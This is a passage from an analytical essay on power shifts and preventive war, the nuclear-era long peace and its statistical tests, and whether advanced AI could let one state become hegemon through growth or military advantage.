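Fearon's model explains why a Russian promise could not have removed this fear. Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, ruled millions of Slavs, and its leaders worried that Russian support for Slav causes in the Balkans would break up the empire. Russia could have promised restraint there, but Austria-Hungary would have had little reason to trust the promise, because it would have had to put up with a bolder Russian policy once Russia's army was stronger.

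Fearon does not think this logic caused the war by itself. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia in July 1914, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia. Their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble. That fear was also present during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, which passed without a general war, so it cannot explain why war came in 1914.

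Gilpin's theory is the hardest to judge because almost any great-power war in 1914 would have fitted it, no matter which country started the war. He treats the Anglo-German naval race, the Franco-German quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, and the rivalry in the Balkans as parts of one struggle over who would lead Europe.

Some writers put much less weight on the balance of power. *A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War* (2014) argues that Europe went to war because its leaders made poor decisions, not because of forces beyond their control. Military Strategy Magazine suggests that the arms race resulted from the strategies the great powers had adopted. Germany's fear of falling behind in that race is commonly used to explain both its support for Austria-Hungary and its attack on France. These are good objections to the idea that the shift in power made war inevitable, but weaker objections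 to Fearon's claim that it made German leaders more willing to take risks.

### When leaders misjudge power

Unlike the governments in the worked example, real governments do not know their exact chances of winning, and Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

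The Russo-Japanese War is Fearon's main example. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50 percent if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the Japanese war plan to them could have ruined the plan.

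Warnings failed in July 1914 for a similar reason. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador three days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, Berlin took little notice.

Mistakes like these can cause a war even when the balance of power is steady, so some wars that coincide with a shift may have little to do with it. Shifts can also make such mistakes more dangerous. Fearon suggests that a rising state may fight to prove it is stronger than others think, and a declining state may fight to prove it is not as weak as they think.

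Powell objects that misjudgement cannot explain every war. If Britain had fought in 1939 only because it was unsure what Hitler wanted, better information should have led to a settlement. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way to accommodate him.

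### Concessions that slow the shift

A rising state that fears a preventive war has a reason to limit its own strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) argues that shifts in power need not cause war if states can bargain directly over their future power, for example by demilitarising a border or giving up an arms programme.

In the worked example, this might take only a small concession. The declining state's chance is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and war costs it 0.1. If the rising state accepts limits that keep that chance at 0.4, peace is worth 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war, so a slightly larger concession would make it prefer peace. The rising state would get about 0.7, compared with 0.5 if its rival attacked and war cost it 0.1 as well. Fearon sees something similar in older European diplomacy, when a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take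 some too.

But some sources of power, such as a growing population or a lead in industry, are harder for a government to trade away than a province or a fleet.

Concessions by the weaker side can also shift power further against it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that a long series of concessions need not end in war if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The danger comes from conceding something like a mountain pass, which can change the balance all at once. Powell adds that if war is costly, the change has to be fairly large to cause one.

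Britain's concessions to the United States carried little of this danger, because they hardly affected the defence of the British Isles.

### Rising powers whose growth slows

Waiting makes sense for a rising state only while it expects to keep rising. Beckley argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that the most dangerous states of the past 150 years were fast-growing powers whose growth had slowed. Years of growth had given them strong forces and large ambitions, and had alarmed their rivals. The slowdown then persuaded their leaders that they had limited time to act. In Doran's related theory of power cycles, a state at the height of its success suddenly finds the trend turning against it.

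In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), Beckley describes several of these "peaking powers":

- After the depressions of the 1880s, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and seized territory overseas.
- Russia occupied parts of Manchuria and Korea around 1900.
- Germany and Japan turned to conquest after their economic crises between the world wars.
- Russia put pressure on its neighbours after the financial crisis of 2008, and later annexed Crimea.
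- Japan, when its post-war boom ended in the 1970s, relied on trade, investment and diplomacy.

Beckley says that none of the powers he studied became less ambitious. He expects them to use force more often when foreign markets are closed, supply routes are unsafe and the government is authoritarian. The pattern is plausible, but he is explaining expansion, which is much broader than war between great powers. American expansion led to a war with Spain, a far weaker country, and Beckley writes that only some of his cases triggered major wars.

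Brands and Beckley (2021) argue in *China Is a Declining Power* that the United States should prepare for a major war because China's rise is ending. Beckley points out that China's growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s. In the same decade, China lent much more abroad, built warships quickly and put military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. In a review of the book in which the two developed their argument, Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to China's slowdown but questioned their comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941.

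The comparison with 1914 is the weaker of the two. Germany's economy was still growing quickly then, and its leaders feared Russia's growth more than a slowdown at home. It is also uncertain whether China has peaked. Most of the forecasts in Moyer et al. show China overtaking the United States before 2060. If Chinese leaders believe such forecasts, they have good reason to wait.

According to Tufts Now (2026), Beckley argues that the world's leading powers are generally stagnating, and that this brings both benefits and dangers. Slower growth everywhere would probably mean fewer large, rapid shifts in power, which makes preventive war less likely in Powell's model.

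## Whether the record still applies in the nuclear age

All seven of Levy's general wars since 1688 began before any state had nuclear weapons. Allison's file and its list of candidates include seven rivalries from the second half of the twentieth century onwards, and only one of them ended in war. Older cases such as France in 1792 and Germany in 1914 are poor guides to a contest between the United States and China if nuclear weapons explain the change, but they still belong in the sample if the great powers have just been lucky since 1945.

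### The case for setting the older wars aside

Germany lost the First World War with its cities almost undamaged, but the United States and China could each destroy many of the other's largest cities within hours, regardless of who was winning on the battlefield. In Powell's bargaining model, no shift in power is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half of what the two sides are competing for.

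The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker cannot prevent that retaliation. Nuclear powers therefore build second-strike forces, weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. These forces remove most of the appeal of preventive war. German leaders in 1914 could hope to defeat Russia before its army became too strong, but a state that attacks a rival that has second-strike forces can expect nuclear retaliation even if its attack goes well.

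*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) gives nuclear weapons as a main reason to expect that the next shift in power will be more peaceful than earlier ones. It adds that conventional weapons now favour the defender. They did in 1914 too, as the paper notes, but many leaders misjudged them and expected a short war that the attacker would win. An advantage for the defender therefore prevents war only if governments recognise it, whereas the effects of a nuclear strike are much harder to misjudge.

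Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University in China, calls it a fallacy to apply the Thucydides Trap to the United States and China, because every war Allison studied was conventional (*高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”*, interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). He accepts that the theory may hold for states without nuclear weapons. He also worries that Americans who believe Allison will decide to fight China sooner rather than later. By Gao's account, Allison said at Davos in 2026 that the two countries could coexist, but still defended the logic of the trap.

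Gao is right that none of Allison's twelve wars had nuclear weapons on both sides. The United States used them against Japan in 1945, but Japan had none. The file also includes one rivalry between nuclear powers, the Cold War, which it says stayed peaceful in large part because of those weapons. This supports Gao, but one case is weak evidence for the "inevitable peace" he predicts. He also says this peace requires China to be powerful, its army to be invincible, and the United States to recognise both. If nuclear weapons were enough to keep the peace, China would not need an invincible army. A Chinese build-up meant to meet these conditions could also strengthen the American argument for acting early, which Gao fears.

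### Trade, conquest and norms

Trade has failed to prevent war before, even though it gives great powers something to lose. *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley 2025) reports that world trade grew tenfold between 1850 and 1913. The First World War began the next year. Some research links trade to fewer military disputes, but the evidence on war itself is weaker. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier study of disputes with war as the outcome and found no effect, though wars are so rare that such a test could easily miss a modest effect. In any case, as He and his co-authors note, tariffs and technology controls have already weakened the economic ties between the United States and China.

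Conquest is also less profitable than it was. Beckley writes that more than 160 foreign occupations since 1900 have faced insurgencies, and that nearly 90 per cent of corporate assets in advanced economies are now intangible, such as software and patents, which an invader cannot carry off. This is a good reason not to invade a rich country for its wealth. It matters less for Taiwan, which Beijing wants mainly for political reasons, and even less in a contest over world leadership, where the aim may not be annexation, as when Britain fought Napoleon.

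The norm against taking territory by force is also stronger now. Most states have refused to recognise Russia's annexations in Ukraine, which He et al. take as evidence that the norm survives. Russia invaded anyway, so the norm can make conquest less attractive without preventing it.

### Whether the long peace could be luck

If general wars start at a rate of two a century, or a 2 per cent chance each year, the chance of having none in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98⁷⁷, or 21 per cent. By 2026 the gap had reached 81 years and the chance had fallen to 19 per cent, still far above the usual 5 per cent threshold for ruling out luck.

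The result depends heavily on which wars are counted. The last row of the table includes any war with great powers on both sides. There were at least seven of these between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. The most recent such war was the Korean War, which ended in 1953.

| Wars counted | Yearly risk | Years without one, to 2026 | Chance of a gap that long | Year the chance falls below 5% |
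|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wars, at the rate since 1495 | 2% | 81 | 19% | 2094 |
| General wars, at the rate of 1815–1945 | 1.5% | 81 | 28% | 2139 |
| Any war between great powers, at the rate of 1815–1945 | 5.4% | 73 | 2% | 2008 |

The absence of general war since 1945 could easily be luck. Europe went 99 years without one between 1815 and 1914, before nuclear weapons existed, and the present gap will not match that until 2044. But luck is a poor explanation for the absence of any war between great powers since 1953. The formula somewhat overstates how surprising that gap is, because it assumes that wars are spread evenly, and four of the seven wars before 1945 began within 18 years of each other. Even so, how great powers treat each other has probably changed.

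How much this should change a forecast depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of general war was equally likely to stay at 2 per cent or fall to 0.2 per cent. After 81 years without a general war, they should put about 81 per cent on the lower figure. They should still put the chance of a general war in the next 50 years at about 20 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the risk never fell.

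### Tests for a change after 1945

Researchers have also looked for a change in wars of all kinds, which provide far more data than great-power wars alone. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states in a position to fight each other exchanged fire. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell when the Cold War ended, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century. He found no clear trend in how deadly wars were once they began.

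*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It defines large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole list. In 62 per cent of them, some stretch of 64 years or more had as few large wars as the period from 1940 to 2003, which suggests that the long peace is an ordinary lull.

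Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker objected that this kind of conclusion does not directly compare the years before and after the Second World War, a comparison that gives a very different result. About 39 of the 95 wars began after 1939. If size were unrelated to date, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would be among those 39 is only about 2 per cent. Both figures are correct. Clauset tests whether a lull this long is likely to occur somewhere in the record, while the direct comparison tests whether it is likely to occur in these particular years. The direct comparison is fair if there was a reason to expect a change after 1945 before looking at the data, and nuclear weapons are such a reason. It is less fair if people chose the date because the deadliest war on the list had just ended.

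Other tests let the data choose the date:

- Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths in the same 95 wars and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it.
- Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, report that the date is very uncertain, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. They propose narrowing it down by tracking words such as "pacifist" in millions of books, although someone has to decide how much weight words should have against deaths.
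- Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes in two datasets that include civil wars. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994.
- *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found little evidence of a decline in the raw number of battle deaths, but did find one after adjusting for the growth of world population.

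The change around 1910 complicates the case that nuclear weapons caused the change in 1950. If the years from 1910 to 1950 were unusually violent, the later change may have been a return to more normal levels. Adjusting for population measures an average person's risk of dying in battle, but Clauset objects that it assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

None of these tests isolates the great powers, and most of the wars in the data were between states without nuclear weapons. Clauset suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and south-east Asia, leaving the world total unchanged. His result is therefore compatible with nuclear weapons strongly affecting the few states that have them.

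More peaceful years would settle the question only slowly. Clauset estimated that large wars would have to stay as rare as they were in 1940–2003 for about another hundred years before luck became an unlikely explanation. Having no large wars at all would have shortened the wait by a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine has ruled that out. His date is close to the 2094 in the table above, so neither method would give an answer until around the end of the century.

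### How nuclear powers could still fight

The long peace included some narrow escapes. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Fear of retaliation does little to prevent mistakes like these, because those involved may think the war has already started. Nobody knows how close these incidents came to causing a nuclear war, but they could have been fairly dangerous and still not have led to one. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten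 would have been about 60 per cent.

Nuclear weapons can make smaller wars seem safer, since each side expects the other to stop before the fighting turns nuclear. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the mountains of Kashmir the following year. Some scholars accept that a regional war over Taiwan, Korea or the South China Sea could involve both the United States and China, but they expect both governments to keep it limited.

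*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers compared battle deaths from one year to the next in wars since 1946. Each further year of fighting carried about a 10 per cent risk that the war would become roughly twice as deadly, and a 1 per cent risk that it would become at least ten times as deadly. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. Their data on year-to-year changes in interstate wars cover only 18 conflicts, none between nuclear-armed great powers, which have the most reason to avoid escalation.

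A limited war over Taiwan would fit poorly with the claim about hegemons, because it could end American leadership in Asia while being far too small to count as a general war.

The best-known warnings of 2026 compare the present with 1914. The historian Odd Arne Westad sees a similar combination of long peace, close economic ties, rising nationalism and new powers in both periods. His book *The Coming Storm* was published just after the United States joined Israel in bombing Iran. According to the Claremont Review of Books, it warns that Israel's conflicts with the Palestinians and its neighbours could merge with other clashes into a larger war. James Lindsay, who interviewed Westad for the Council on Foreign Relations, stresses that wars can begin without anyone choosing them. Several leaders in 1914 threatened war to get their way, until backing down looked worse to them than going ahead.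 Some also began to think that if war was coming, it would be better to fight soon. Westad's main advice is to end small conflicts before they spread.

The comparison with 1914 applies best to the time pressure in a crisis. Railways and telegraphs had made mobilisation so fast that governments treated it as an act of war, and missiles leave even less time to think. The comparison applies less well to the argument for fighting now rather than later, which made some sense to leaders who thought they could win in a few months but makes little sense if a war would be ruinous whenever it came.

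### Peace without a new hegemon

He and his co-authors expect the United States and China to be the two leading powers in a divided system for perhaps two decades, until countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia narrow the gap. They agree with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz that two-power systems are relatively stable. Copeland's theory implies the opposite, because under it a declining state is more willing to attack when it has only one rival. The Cold War is the main evidence for Waltz's view, but both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it, so it cannot show whether the two-power system or the weapons kept the peace.

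Without a general war, there would be no winning coalition to replace existing international institutions, so He and his co-authors expect bodies such as the United Nations to survive, with rival powers pulling them in different directions. They consider the most realistic peaceful future to be "peaceful coexistence", in which the great powers neither fight nor agree on much. They also describe a more cooperative arrangement, in which great and regional powers would manage problems together, but note that past versions depended on victory in a major war.

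If nuclear weapons prevent the wars that used to bring new leaders to power, they may also prevent new leaders from emerging, so peace would not necessarily mean a peaceful succession. The claim that no new hegemon has emerged without a major war could then stay true for a century simply because nobody took over. The closest precedent for a peaceful succession between nuclear powers is the end of the Cold War, but in that case the challenger collapsed and the existing leader stayed in place.

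American attitudes to China have softened recently, which makes coexistence more plausible. Haiminis and Yeger (2026) argue in *The End of the Second Cold War* that official American strategy now treats China mainly as an economic and industrial competitor and no longer as an ideological enemy. But they date the start of the hostile period to around 2011, so attitudes have changed twice in fifteen years and could change again.

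### Whether rising powers have stopped appearing

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Beckley gives another reason why the record might no longer apply. He argues that true rising powers appeared only in the past 250 years, when industry allowed wealth, population and armies to grow together. Before 1820, world income per person grew by less than 2 per cent a century. Now productivity is growing slowly, workforces are shrinking and conquest is rarely profitable. By his count, five new great powers emerged between 1850 and 1949, and only China has emerged since.

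The first part of this argument fits Germany and the United States well, but not Britain, which already had the strongest navy in the eighteenth century, before its industry pulled ahead of France's. Beckley says that the British state only extracted more from a poor economy. That is largely true, but extracting more was enough to beat rivals whose economies were also poor. Industry made shifts in power faster and larger, but such shifts could happen without it.

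The count of new great powers is weaker evidence than it looks. If new powers still appeared at a rate of five a century, the chance of at most one appearing in 75 years would be about 11 per cent. The five also seem to include the Soviet Union, although Russia was already one of the two strongest powers in Europe in 1815. Without the Soviet Union, the rate falls to four a century and the chance rises to about 20 per cent.

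China is the most important test, and Beckley and He's group draw opposite conclusions about it from nearly the same figures. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from 12 per cent of the American level in 2000 to 70 per cent in 2020, then fell to 64 per cent in 2024. Beckley sees a peak, but He's group looks back to 1960, when the United States produced about 40 per cent of world output and China 4 per cent. By 2024 the American share was 26.5 per cent and the Chinese share 16.6 per cent, and the group expects the gap to keep narrowing. Four years are too few to establish a peak, especially since high American inflation and a strong dollar account for part of the fall.

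Beckley's population figures are more persuasive. He writes that China will lose about 240 million working-age adults over the next 25 years, nearly a quarter of its total, while the United States gains about eight million. India's workforce will keep growing into the 2040s, and He et al. cite a projection that India will become the second-largest economy, behind China. Beckley doubts that India can become a true great power, because nearly a quarter of its working-age adults had never attended school as of 2020.

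Even if he is right, peace might not follow for some time, because struggling states may use force while they still can, as he argued in earlier work on peaking powers.

The forecast also depends on technology continuing to add little to growth. Beckley cites economists who expect AI to add about one percentage point a year. If it adds much more, a country with a shrinking workforce could still rise quickly.

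## Whether advanced AI could create a new hegemon

The history of hegemonic transitions matters for AI only if AI can change which state leads. No earlier technology made a state the leading power simply because that state was ahead in it. Britain and the United States each took decades to turn an industrial lead into world leadership, and some countries that led in new industries never became the leading power. President Donald Trump seems to think AI can change which state leads. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026).

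### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In Modelski and Thompson's theory, the next leader is the country where a cluster of new industries appears first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a stronger version from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become hegemons through a near-monopoly on innovation in these leading sectors.

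Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. In his account, the country that gains most is the one that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest, wherever the inventors lived. Drezner and other reviewers summarise the cases in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025), a roundtable on the book:

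- **Britain** had trade associations that supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machinery and the factory system therefore spread quickly.
- **The United States** overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century, although Germany had the star chemists. American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries, and machine tools spread widely.
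- **Japan** dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, recalls how much American officials feared being overtaken. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Germany and Japan are the most useful cases for choosing between the two theories, because both led in important new industries without becoming the leading economy. But their smaller populations could also explain why neither did. Germany had about 67 million people in 1913, and the United States had about 97 million. In 1990 Japan had half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the American income per head to have an economy as large. Kang argues in the same roundtable that Japan was never likely to catch up, but that China is likely to.

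Ding also asks a narrower question than who becomes a hegemon. He told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book tries to explain only how technology could have made Britain the most productive economy, not the whole of its rise. Britain held more than half of the world's naval strength in 1719, long before steam engines drove its factories. The United States had the largest economy by 1913 but did not lead the other powers until the 1940s. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out in the roundtable that not every country that is good at spreading technology becomes a hegemon.

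Drezner finds Ding's theory persuasive about the past but doubts that it helps with the present, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. The theory also implies that countries set a power transition in motion decades before it happens. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China in AI because it can spread computer scientists and AI specialists more widely through its economy. If he is right, it matters more for a country to have many firms that can use a good model than to have the best model.

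### How quickly a growth advantage adds up

A country gains on its rivals only if it grows faster than they do. If AI speeds up every economy equally, the ranking stays the same. The time it takes for one economy to double in size relative to another is roughly:

0.693 ÷ the difference in their yearly growth rates

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the formula treats growth as continuous. The next table applies the formula to market-price figures for 2024, when China's GDP was 64 per cent of America's and the United States produced 26.5 per cent of world output.

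| Growth advantage | Relative size doubles in | China overtakes the United States in | The United States reaches half of world output in | The United States reaches 90 per cent in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 23 years | 15 years | 34 years | 107 years |
| 10 percentage points | 7 years | 4.5 years | 10 years | 32 years |
| 30 percentage points | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 11 years |

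The third column assumes that China has the advantage over the United States, and the last two assume that the United States has it over everyone else.

Industrial powers have typically risen at the rate in the top row or more slowly. The American share of world GDP roughly doubled between 1870 and 1913 because the US economy grew about 1.7 points a year faster than the world economy. China came close to the middle row between 2000 and 2020, when its GDP at market exchange rates gained on America's by nearly 9 points a year. Some of that gain came from a stronger currency, and much of the rest came from adopting existing technology, which a country already at the technological frontier cannot rely on. No large economy has ever sustained a rate close to the one in the bottom row.

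Beckley cites a forecast that AI will add about one percentage point a year to growth. At that rate, a country that got all of the gain while the others got none would need 69 years to double its relative size. AI would then matter about as much as earlier industrial technologies did, and governments would have decades to adjust. For AI to quickly put one state in charge of the world, growth would have to be near the rate in the bottom row of the table, or AI would have to produce a military breakthrough that does not depend on growth.

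### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Most discussions assume that a state would gain this advantage through weapons. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considers a peaceful route, in which the leading country grows until all others are economically insignificant. He calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

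His argument starts from the fact that people limit growth today, because an economy cannot turn its output into more workers very quickly. Advanced AI and robots could remove that limit. Output would pay for more machines that do the work of people, and those machines would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson's simplest model is:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

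Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country's economy starts at twice the size of another's, and they initially grow at 10 and 5 per cent a year. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times its size after nine. Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite in year ten, so the formula can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.

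Trade weakens the argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States has a quarter of world output and the other countries trade freely with each other, together they form a larger economy and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country, or a bloc of allies, needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He thinks AI could raise the United States to about 70 per cent of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. That comparison looks too generous, since Maddison's estimates show Britain's share roughly tripling between 1700 and 1870, from about 3 to 9 per cent. The rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500. A rise on the smaller scale would leave the United States with just over half of world output.

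Supply chains are a smaller problem for a would-be hegemon. No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade could reduce every country's output by perhaps two-thirds for a time. But an economy that doubles every year would recover from a fall that large in about 19 months.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that rivals could copy the leader's technology, since they can imitate discoveries that the leader has to make itself. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping factories abroad, for example in Germany, to build new machines there. To stop the technology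 from spreading, the US government would have to block these companies' most profitable sales.

Britain tried something similar by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left in 1789 and was soon spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

A comment on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted on the forum LessWrong argues that AI secrets would be easier to keep. Once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important details, and rivals will have no human staff to recruit as spies. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument is reasonable for research, but it does not apply to products, which other countries can still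 buy and study.

Davidson thinks one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of a government might also attempt it. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

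### Chips, weapons and slow organisations

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could change the basis of national power. Historically, a state's influence rested on its wealth and population. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a government can turn money directly into labour, and its strength will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI.

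They also describe two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its rivals by conventional means, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but those rivals would still have a working nuclear deterrent. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", the state could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down any missiles its rivals fired.

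*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out Cortés's tens of thousands of indigenous allies and the smallpox that killed much of the Aztec capital's population during the war. A strategic monopoly would need very large numbers of sensors and interceptors, and a rival that saw them being deployed could build more submarines or hide its launchers better. The paper's list of possible weapons shows how AI might upset nuclear deterrence, but it gives no reason to think any of them is close.

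In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

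That was an early test, and newer models may already do better. The argument about organisations is stronger, because AI cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years. But governments can remove many such obstacles when they are frightened enough, as the United States did when it built up its navy during the Second World War. Military uses of AI may therefore spread faster than civilian ones.

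The main disagreement is over whether AI needs people to adopt it. Electricity raised productivity only after managers redesigned their factories, which is why Ding emphasizes engineers and training. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could be different because it replaces workers and could spread itself. If so, chips and power stations would matter more than a broad base of skills. Otherwise, AI could still change which country leads, but more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI to electricity, and Ding argues that electricity was part of an industrial revolution that put the United States ahead of Britain.

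### What an AI empire would cost

The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay on AI empires in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their view that the United States and China are gaining power over other countries by controlling the models, chips, energy and capital behind advanced AI, while everyone else becomes a dependent user. For example, a government may run its public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a company may build its product on a service that the owner can reprice or switch off overnight. The essay compares this control to Britain's hold on coaling stations, telegraph cables and the Suez Canal.

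*谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (虎嗅网, 2026), an essay in Chinese translation, argues that empires usually exhaust themselves and that the AI contest may depend less on who builds human-level AI first than on who can pay for the race. It argues that a great power can afford only two of three things: a technological lead, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. It reports that the American government spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence in 2024. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips.

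Their main technological example is the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. They say it erased a century of British advantage almost immediately. The ship did give Germany a chance to catch up, and Germany had a comparable one in service within about three years. But Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 and still had far more modern battleships than Germany when the war began. The example shows that a rival can copy a breakthrough quickly, but that a rich leader can stay ahead by spending more.

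The argument about debt is weaker. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a government that borrows in a currency it issues, and that treating it as one confuses money with real resources. Britain's huge debt after the Napoleonic Wars did not stop it from becoming a hegemon, which supports him up to a point. A government would find it harder to borrow its way out of a shortage of electricity or chips.

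### How much the American lead is worth

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. This comparison covers only released models and their performance on tests, which is weak evidence of how widely each country's firms and armed forces use AI.

If two countries follow the same growth path six months apart, whether the gap matters depends on how fast they are growing.

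| Output doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5 per cent |
| 1 year | 41 per cent |
| 1 month | 64 times the rival's output |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI. A six-month lead would then give a country an advantage slightly smaller than the GDP advantage the United States already has over China at market prices, which has not made the United States dominant. The lead would be decisive only if growth were much faster, or if the leader used the six months to stop its rival from following.

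### A new hegemon or a longer American lead

By most definitions the United States is already the hegemon, so an American victory in the AI race would extend its leadership rather than cause a hegemonic transition. Much of the writing on the race treats winning it as a change of hegemon. Modelski allowed for a hegemon extending its leadership when he counted Britain twice. The claim about new hegemons since 1688 would not apply to an American victory.

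Mearsheimer's definition of a hegemon, which no state has ever met, leads to a different answer. He allowed one exception, a state that could destroy its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation, and this is almost exactly what Hendrycks and his co-authors mean by a strategic monopoly.

| Outcome | New hegemon by Gilpin's definition? | New hegemon by Mearsheimer's? |
|---|---|---|
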